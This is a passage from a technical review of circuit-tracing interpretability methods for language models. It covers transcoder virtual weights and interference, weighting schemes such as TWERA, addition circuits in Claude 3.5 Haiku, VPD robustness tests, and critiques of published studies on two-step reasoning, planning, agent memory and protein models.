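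Olah and colleagues say they studied attribution graphs primarily to avoid interference. A feature that is inactive on a prompt contributes nothing to that prompt's graph, however large its virtual weights are. This removes most interference, but the remaining connections are not guaranteed to matter on other prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues looked for interference in their 18-layer model. They took 1,000 features that appeared in graphs for addition prompts and checked, over about 150 million tokens, whether the features joined by each of their connections were ever active together. Even among the largest one-millionth of positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. This suggests interference but doesn't prove it, since some of these connections might matter on rare text outside the sample.

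### Weighting connections by how often features meet

One remedy is to combine each virtual weight with statistics about when the two features are active. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the average direct contribution of the source to the target, counting only tokens where the target is active:

$$V^{\mathrm{ERA}}_{s \to t} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\, V_{s \to t}.$$

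Here $\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise, and the average runs over all tokens in the dataset. Weak activations often respond to unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer to give more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. Their target-weighted version, TWERA, is

$$V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{s \to t}.$$

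The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's. Four invented sources for the same target show how the score behaves:

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active with the target | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Active with the target on some tokens | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Strongly active on nearly every token | 0.02 | 40 | 0.8 |
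| Switches the target off | −3 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA correctly removes the first connection. When Ameisen and colleagues applied it to a feature that promotes the names of games, many unrelated connections disappeared from the top of the list, while interpretable ones remained, including one from a feature for ultimate frisbee.

The third row shows a fault in TWERA, which gives the source the highest score because it is so active, even though its virtual weight is tiny. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases, so besides filtering out interference, TWERA changes which of the remaining connections seem important. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that this makes the results depend on the dataset, which limits TWERA's reliability as a purely weight-based method. The objection is serious for claims about all prompts, because a different collection of text could change the ranking without any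 change in the network.

The fourth row shows why TWERA misses inhibition. If a source reliably switches the target off, the two are never active at the same time, so the connection's score is zero. Both scores also leave out connections through attention.

### Testing weights by their effect on predictions

A more direct way to identify interference is to remove a weight and measure the effect. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder plus an error term, then expanded the model into 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

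The analysis used two measures of a weight, effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness estimates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For weights into features, effectiveness also covers inhibition. If a weight contributes −3 and keeps a feature's pre-activation at −1, removing it would raise the pre-activation to 2 and could activate the feature.

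The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The model can still complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E" because other contributions outweigh this one. Tokens and outputs need no learned dictionary, so a bad choice of features can't explain this example.

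Even without interference, looking at only one type of connection can be misleading. One feature in the model activates on line breaks in code, but its largest positive direct weights come from token positions. Turner and colleagues found that positions also affect the feature through attention, and that the two effects almost cancel. The direct weights alone would wrongly suggest that position determines when the feature activates.

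Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, nearly half of all weights were helpful on average. But Turner and colleagues estimate, by adding up the effects of removing weights one at a time, that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness. They conclude that identifying interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading global circuits, and that further progress probably requires a better set of units.

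### Two-digit addition

The other remedy is to study only the features that matter for a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept the features that were active on at least 10 of those prompts.

The restriction makes the problem much smaller. In the 18-layer model, which has similar but less precise addition features, 2,931 features are prominent on these prompts. They form at most 4.3 million pairs, compared with about 50 trillion for a dictionary of 10 million features. The restriction also removes connections to features unrelated to addition, which would otherwise be a major source of interference.

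Because the prompts cover every case, a 100-by-100 grid of a feature's activations fully describes its behavior on the task. The grids show three main types of feature. "Add" features detect one of the numbers, or a property of it such as its last digit. Lookup-table features detect combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. Sum features detect properties of the answer, such as a last digit of 5.

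The virtual weights connected these types in a sensible order, from the numbers to the combinations to the sum. For example, features that promote a number ending in 5 receive input from both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 can't establish this general rule, since a "7 + 8" feature has no role in that sum. Ameisen and colleagues could interpret most connections in this way.

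They also explain why the lookup step is necessary. With attention patterns held fixed, each number makes its own separate contribution to a feature's pre-activation $p$, so

$$p(1+4) + p(2+3) = p(1+3) + p(2+4).$$

If both terms on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must be too. A feature meant to detect a sum of 5 in one step would therefore also respond to a sum of 4 or 6, so the model needs an intermediate step. The same argument applies to any pair of numbers.

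Addition is the clearest case so far of virtual weights explaining behavior across many prompts. But attention has to bring both numbers to the equals sign, and the virtual weights don't show how it does so. They also describe the replacement model, which may not add the way Claude does. The perturbation tests on 36 + 59 support the general structure but not every detail.

### Why other behaviors are harder

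Researchers can list every input for only a few tasks. Even for addition, Ameisen and colleagues mislabeled features when they relied on examples from ordinary text. They mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 usually came next. The grids exposed the mistake, but no comparable grid exists for requests that a model should refuse. For those requests, they had partial success, finding that general "harmful request" features receive input from features for specific kinds of harm. But they mostly found global connections difficult to understand.

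Global weights also leave out attention. To include it, researchers would need a separate set of global weights for every attention head and for combinations of heads that act in sequence. They would also have to know when each head attends to which position, and freezing the attention patterns leaves that unexplained.

The features may also be too specific to support a general claim. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features in larger CLTs tended to be even less general. Two graphs may therefore show different features with the same function. Researchers can group such features by hand, but the claim that a mechanism recurs then depends partly on how they chose the groups.

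### Whether explanations of single prompts add up

Ameisen and colleagues say the ultimate goal of circuit research is a set of interpretable units whose connections are valid on every input, and they acknowledge that their own graphs are valid only locally. One approach is to explain many prompts separately and combine the results. Bushnaq and colleagues raise two objections to doing this with attribution graphs.

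Their first objection is that an attribution graph records how strongly each node influenced another but doesn't specify the function that connects them, so nobody can calculate the network's output from the graph alone. The recorded strengths can also mislead. If an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in a feature may have almost no effect on the attention weights, so gradient-based methods tend to underestimate the effect of removing the feature. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the graphs they build with their own method, VPD, have the same limitation.

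Users of local replacement models can partly generalize beyond one prompt, because they also have the transcoders. In the toy network, the graph for an input of 2 gives feature 1 a contribution of 0.8. A researcher who knows the feature's encoder can calculate that on an input of 4 its activation is 3 and its contribution is 2.4. The transcoders therefore provide the replacement model's function between features, but the error terms for a new input still have to come from the original network.

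The second objection is that explanations can be exact on individual inputs without combining into a general explanation of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine splitting a network's weights into one component for each training example, built to give the right output on that example alone, plus a leftover component that makes the total equal the original weights. The explanation for each example is short and accurate, but together the explanations amount to a lookup table.

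A network with a single weight that computes $3x$ shows the problem. Suppose we split the weight into three components: 3 for the input 1, 3 for the input 2, and a leftover of −3. The components still sum to 3, and each of the first two, used alone, gives the right output for its own input. But if we keep both and drop the leftover, the network computes $6x$, which is wrong on both inputs.

To rule this out, Bushnaq and colleagues require that the parts a network doesn't need on an input can be removed in any combination without changing its output. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sets of parts needed for inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, it follows that

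$$f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_2).$$

A researcher can then merge the two explanations into one that works for both inputs, and keep adding more. A test that only removes all the unneeded parts at once wouldn't be enough, because the lookup table passes it.

An experiment on dictionary size suggests transcoders are more prone to this kind of splitting than VPD. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased VPD's capacity eightfold, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. PLTs and CLTs used nearly all their available features at both sizes tested, and a further check suggested many of the extra features were narrower versions of existing ones.

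The best defense of using local graphs is that a transcoder's features and virtual weights are the same on every input, and its encoders determine which features are active. Researchers therefore don't have to choose which parts to keep when they combine explanations from different prompts. The combined explanation is the global replacement model, which they can test by running it on new text.

That reply answers the extreme case of one component per example, but leaves two problems. On a demanding test, the best CLT for the 18-layer model, run unaided, matched the original model's predictions only half the time, so the combined explanation is far from complete. A CLT can also predict correctly on every input while using a lookup table, as the one trained on a Boolean network did. A more modest approach is to choose a family of prompts, check whether the same connections recur across it,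 and perturb those connections on prompts that weren't used to find them. This can support a claim about the family without showing that all the explanations combine.

### How far VPD meets its own standard

To test VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues again let an optimizer scale down the supposedly unimportant subcomponents to do as much damage as possible, with the same choices for all 128 text sequences. KL divergence from the original model rose steeply with the number of optimization steps:

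| Optimization steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing uniformly over all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give a KL divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the decomposed model does much worse than that, even though every subcomponent marked as fully important is still in place. The decomposition therefore fails the strict requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination.

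Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement. In a network with superposition, unused circuits add small amounts of noise that mostly cancel. Suppose 10,000 unused parts each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their sum typically has a magnitude of about 1, but an adversary that removes only the parts adding −0.01 can raise it to about 50. It would be odd to call all these parts important for that reason.

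This point is fair, but it may not excuse the whole failure. Bushnaq and colleagues made the optimizer share its choices across sequences so that it would exploit systematic flaws instead of noise on a single input. They expect substantially better robustness is possible, but they don't know how much is necessary for explanations to combine. As a practical standard, they suggest asking which removals a researcher is likely to make. For example, a researcher might try to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the parts it needs for the subject.

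A case study by Bushnaq and colleagues shows that whether a small explanation works can depend on which other subcomponents are present. On the prompt "< u , v", the model gives a closing ">" a probability of 55%. A graph of 14 subcomponents predicts ">" correctly when all the others are absent, but it fails completely when an adversary can bring others back. When they required robustness to an adversary, even the graph for the shorter prompt "< u" needed 162 subcomponents.

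Less adversarial tests give better results. With all subcomponents present and only the leftover weights removed, the model's cross-entropy was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original model. With the unimportant subcomponents randomly scaled, it was 2.84. Merging explanations from many prompts is unlikely to produce the worst possible combination, so these figures may be a better guide to whether VPD's explanations of different prompts can be combined. A direct test would merge the important subcomponents from two prompts, then ten, then a thousand, and measure each time how much the predictions on the first prompt change.

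## How published studies have used each model to support a claim

Claims about the original network need evidence from outside the replacement model. Researchers studying multi-step reasoning, planning, agent memory and proteins have tried to provide that evidence in different ways, not always successfully.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that it internally works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas, while also using a shortcut. The model could have given the same answer without these two steps if it had memorized a similar sentence.

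Lindsey and colleagues built a local replacement model with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). In its attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both promote "say Austin" features. By itself, the graph shows two-step reasoning in the replacement model, and Lindsey and colleagues treat two-step reasoning in Claude as a hypothesis.

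To test the hypothesis, they reversed the contribution of one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but largely spared the "say a capital" features, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but spared "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", Claude gave answers that weren't capitals. If Claude had only retrieved a memorized sentence, we wouldn't expect these interventions to disrupt the place and the request separately.

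They also replaced "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Hanna and colleagues later made the same swap in Gemma 2 2B, with the same result. Similar swaps worked for other places, although places that weren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

Constrained patching guarantees some of these results, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the changes in Claude's answers. The swap is good evidence that Claude can use a representation of the state to choose the capital. However, the "California" features might also promote "Sacramento" directly, whatever the question. Suppressing "say a capital" gave evidence against this, since Claude stopped naming capitals even though "Texas" was not suppressed. Repeating the swap on a prompt that asks for something else about the state, such as its largest city, would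 test this more directly. None of these experiments measures how much of the normal answer comes through "Texas" and how much through the shortcut.

Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped the features before they saw the results, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit. But they ran the tests only on prompts that had already produced an interesting graph. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published examples "existence proofs". This estimate is their own judgment rather than a measured score. It describes how often the method worked, so Claude may still have orderly mechanisms on the other three-quarters.

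Lindsey and colleagues faced the same difficulty in their study of rhyming poems. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude activates features for "rabbit" at the line break, before it writes the line that ends in that word. Changing these features affects the final word only when the change is made at the line break. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either Claude hadn't planned the word or the CLT had no feature for it, and they couldn't tell which.

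### A definition of planning that a network can fail

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* looks for planning in five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. It requires an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the network to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later.
- Backward planning: it also causes the network to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

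Predicting a future word from a network's activations isn't enough to show that the network plans, because a network that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable without a plan. Forward planning alone isn't enough either. After "The capital of Texas", a network may already represent "Austin", but it doesn't need that representation to produce the next word, "is".

The main test uses descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should lead to "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to account for a noun it hasn't written yet. Of the 458 descriptions, 353 need "a" and 105 need "an". Every model chose correctly more than 80% of the time when "a" was needed, but only the largest did when "an" was needed. The two smallest always chose "a". These results come from the original models' outputs, so they don't depend on any replacement model.

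The researchers then built a local replacement model for each prompt, using per-layer transcoders. In the graph for the accountant prompt, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is" and feed into features that promote "an". This makes it plausible that the model plans to say "accountant" before it writes "an", but doesn't establish it.

The causal evidence comes from changing features in the original network's forward pass. The researchers set a model's planning features to zero on examples it had answered correctly and multiplied them by five on examples it had failed. Zeroing the features hurt performance on "an" examples, and boosting them improved it considerably, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect on "a" examples, which a model can get right by defaulting to the more common article. Boosting random features didn't help.

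Removing features gives better evidence of what Qwen normally does than boosting them, because it doesn't depend on unusually strong activation. The boosts show that smaller models can use the features when something else activates them strongly enough.

An "accountant" feature could also favor "an" without any planning, if its decoder vector happens to resemble the output vector for "an". To check, the researchers repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, so that only direct effects remained. Removal then did less damage, and boosting hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the effect therefore depends on intermediate features. A similar control would help show whether the "California" features in Claude promote "Sacramento" directly.

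The researchers found the same mechanism in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where the verb has to agree with a number that comes after it. They use this to answer the objection that Qwen may treat "an accountant" as a single unit spanning several tokens. Their answer seems reasonable, since "is 1 dog" is an unlikely unit.

The result for rhyming couplets was different and meets the first condition. The researchers collected 985 first lines and, at the end of each, multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3 and another rhyme's by 7. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest normally rhymes correctly about 60% of the time.

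For the second, the researchers removed the final word from each line the model had written with steering and from the line it had written without. They then had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. It was about equally likely to reach the new rhyme from either line, so steering had changed the earlier wording without making it lead better to the rhyme. If the researchers had measured only the final word, they would have counted this as planning. Lines from the largest models showed slight signs of preparation, but the researchers conclude that Qwen seldom plans a whole line.

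The study reports that planning features are seldom active in the smallest models, but this finding depends on the transcoders. Each model size has its own, and a feature might appear to be missing because the transcoder's dictionary lacks it, even though the model has it. The boosting results address this concern for the middle sizes, where the features clearly exist, but not for the smallest models, where the researchers rarely found any features to boost.

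### 98.7% agreement, perhaps with error terms

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) base a stronger claim on the absence of features. They study mem0, a system that lets a language model remember facts between conversations. The model extracts facts from a conversation (Write), decides whether to add, update or delete stored facts or do nothing (Manage), and uses stored facts to answer questions (Read). Their main claim is that circuits for Manage appear in smaller models than circuits for Write and Read.

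For each stage and model, they built local replacement models with PLTs for 200 prompts and identified the features that recurred most often. They then set the top ten to zero on held-out prompts and measured the change in the probability of the model's own top answer. Subtracting the change caused by removing random features from the same layers gives what they call the causal gap:

| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
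|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The Write and Read gaps for Qwen-3 0.6B are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Mao and colleagues say this cannot be because the model's transcoders failed to capture the relevant features, since its replacement model had the same top token as the original on 98.7% of test prompts. The figures for the other Qwen sizes were between 97.3% and 98.7%.

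Whether that reply works depends on whether the measurement included error terms, which make a local replacement model match the original whatever its dictionary contains. Without them, 98.7% would be impressive. Mao and colleagues define their local model with error terms but don't state whether they kept them on for this measurement. Their paper doesn't link to code that would settle it, and the name of the `ReplacementModel` object in the *circuit-tracer* library, which they used, doesn't settle it either.

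The reported differences are small enough to suggest that the error terms were on. The test used 50 prompts for each of three stages, so 98.7% corresponds to 148 matches out of 150. The average KL divergence was 0.0004 for the smallest model and at most 0.0026 for the others. For small changes, KL divergence is about half the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, so the typical logit change was about 0.03 to 0.07. Mao and colleagues ran the models in bfloat16, a number format that can represent values between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. Rounding alone could plausibly produce differences of this size, including a few changes of top token.

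Replacing every layer of GPT-2 Large with Kaneko and colleagues' best transcoders gave a KL divergence of 0.083, about 200 times the figure for Qwen-3 0.6B. The smallest and largest Qwen models also had transcoders with fewer active features, yet they matched at least as well as the others. If the score depended mainly on reconstruction quality, we would expect them to match less well, although the networks also differ in size.

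This isn't conclusive, because the prompts are short, follow a template and stop just before the answer, so the original model may be almost certain of the next token. An unaided replacement model could then score far better than it would on ordinary text. One simple check is to set every feature to zero before calculating the error terms. If agreement stayed near 98.7%, the score would provide no information about the features.

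Even a good dictionary might not explain the missing circuits. Qwen-3 0.6B still recalled 54% of facts and answered 34% of questions correctly, so some part of the model performs these tasks. Write and Read often involve copying words from the prompt, which attention can do without much help from the MLPs. Mao and colleagues froze the attention patterns and limited their claim to the MLP pathway. The computation could also be spread over more than ten features. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing 100 features instead of ten raised the Write gap from 0.224 to 0.358, but the study reports this comparison only for the three larger models.

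The Gemma results support the claim better than the 98.7% does, because they show the same order in another family of models with separately trained transcoders. However, when Mao and colleagues gave Gemma-3 4B transcoders with more active features, the gaps for Write, Manage and Read fell to 0.20, 0.34 and 0.22, which weakens this support somewhat. The size of a gap therefore depends on the transcoders, and the two content stages were more sensitive to the change than Manage. Running the same comparison on the 1-billion-parameter model would be more useful, because the circuits seem to be missing there.

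They also tested a second memory system, A-MEM, in which Write produces structured keywords instead of sentences. In A-MEM, Write already had a sizeable causal gap at 0.6 billion parameters, so they limit the claim about order to mem0.

Changes to a single token's probability don't reliably predict performance on the whole task. In the 4-billion-parameter model, which had the largest Write gap, removing Write and Read features throughout the memory system lowered fact recall only from 84% to 79%. The same removal lowered recall from 90% to 24% in the 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model may have other ways of producing the same facts.

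Mao and colleagues also used the features to diagnose failures. When the 8-billion-parameter model gave a wrong answer, they removed the features for each stage in turn and attributed the failure to the stage whose removal lowered that answer's probability most. This identified the right stage in 147 of 193 failures (76.2%), while a language model reading the full record identified it in about 141. The labels came from outside the replacement model, so the features could have failed this test. The result supports using the features for diagnosis, but they could be useful for that without describing the mechanism correctly.

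### A protein model with borrowed attention

The main results in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (Tsui, Talreja and colleagues, 2026) come from a replacement model without error terms. ProtoMech, the framework the paper introduces, uses a CLT to replace the MLPs of ESM2, a language model trained on protein sequences. This small version of ESM2 has six layers and 8 million parameters. The CLT has 3,200 features per layer, 16 of which are active at each position.

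Tsui and colleagues ran the CLT in three ways:

| Version | Input to the CLT's encoders | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | ESM2's true activations | Not rerun |
| Sequential | The altered stream | ESM2's true outputs |
| Full replacement | The altered stream | Recomputed from the altered stream |

Full replacement is a global replacement model. The sequential version is a compromise in which each layer receives errors from earlier MLP replacements but still gets the correct attention output. An error can grow at its own position, but it can't spread to other positions or change what the attention heads copy.

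They measured performance by training separate classifiers and predictors, called probes, on the output of ESM2's last MLP. They then gave the same probes the CLT's reconstruction of that output. One task was to recognize protein families, scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. The other was to predict how mutations affect a protein's function, scored by Spearman correlation. These are the results for the sequential version:

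| Input to the probe | Family F1 | Function correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original ESM2 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| CLT, all features | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| CLT, reduced circuit | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| PLTs, all features | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| PLTs, reduced circuit | 0.49 | 0.35 |

With all its features, the CLT kept about 89% of ESM2's score on families and 82% on function, but the full replacement did much worse. Tsui and colleagues plot the full replacement's scores but don't give the numbers, and they attribute the drop to compounding errors. Even a six-layer network evidently depends heavily on correct attention outputs.

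The family percentage is also inflated because it is measured from an F1 of zero. One in five test sequences belonged to the family, so a probe that labelled every sequence as a member would have an F1 of 0.33. Above that baseline, the CLT kept about 83% of ESM2's advantage and the PLTs about 28%. The CLT's lead over the PLTs is still large on families, but it is only 0.03 on function.

The reduced circuits kept 79% and 74% of the original scores with an average of 150 and 167 features, less than 1% of the total. Tsui and colleagues added features in order of their estimated contribution until the circuit reached 70% of ESM2's score, or the complete CLT's score if that was lower. The percentages are therefore largely a result of this stopping rule, and the small number of features is more informative. It shows that a small part of the replacement model is enough for the probe. It doesn't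 show that ESM2 itself relies on the corresponding computations, because the researchers removed features from the replacement model.

They suggest that the circuits may even remove noise, since on families where ESM2 scored below 0.5, the circuits averaged 0.43 and ESM2 averaged 0.39. But selecting families where ESM2 scored badly favors almost any other predictor, because some of those low scores will be due to chance. If the circuits really do predict better than the model they are meant to copy, they must be computing something different from it.

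To design new proteins, Tsui and colleagues raised the activations of circuit features and changed the amino acids where ESM2's predictions shifted. They used the direct version for the CLT and corrected for the error on the unmodified protein, which works like adding an error term, but the PLTs had to use the sequential version. Across seven proteins and four summary scores, the CLT did at least as well as the PLTs in 20 of 28 comparisons (71%). This share fell to 61% when both used the sequential version. A separate neural network trained on laboratory data scored the designs, so the fitness values are also predictions.

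ProtoMech's graphs of individual proteins come from a local replacement model. In the graph for a protein kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins, a first-layer feature for the amino acid arginine feeds a third-layer feature for a known three-part motif that includes arginine. This match with known biology is good evidence that the features respond to something real. A researcher would have to suppress the arginine signal in ESM2 itself to find out whether the model builds the motif from it.
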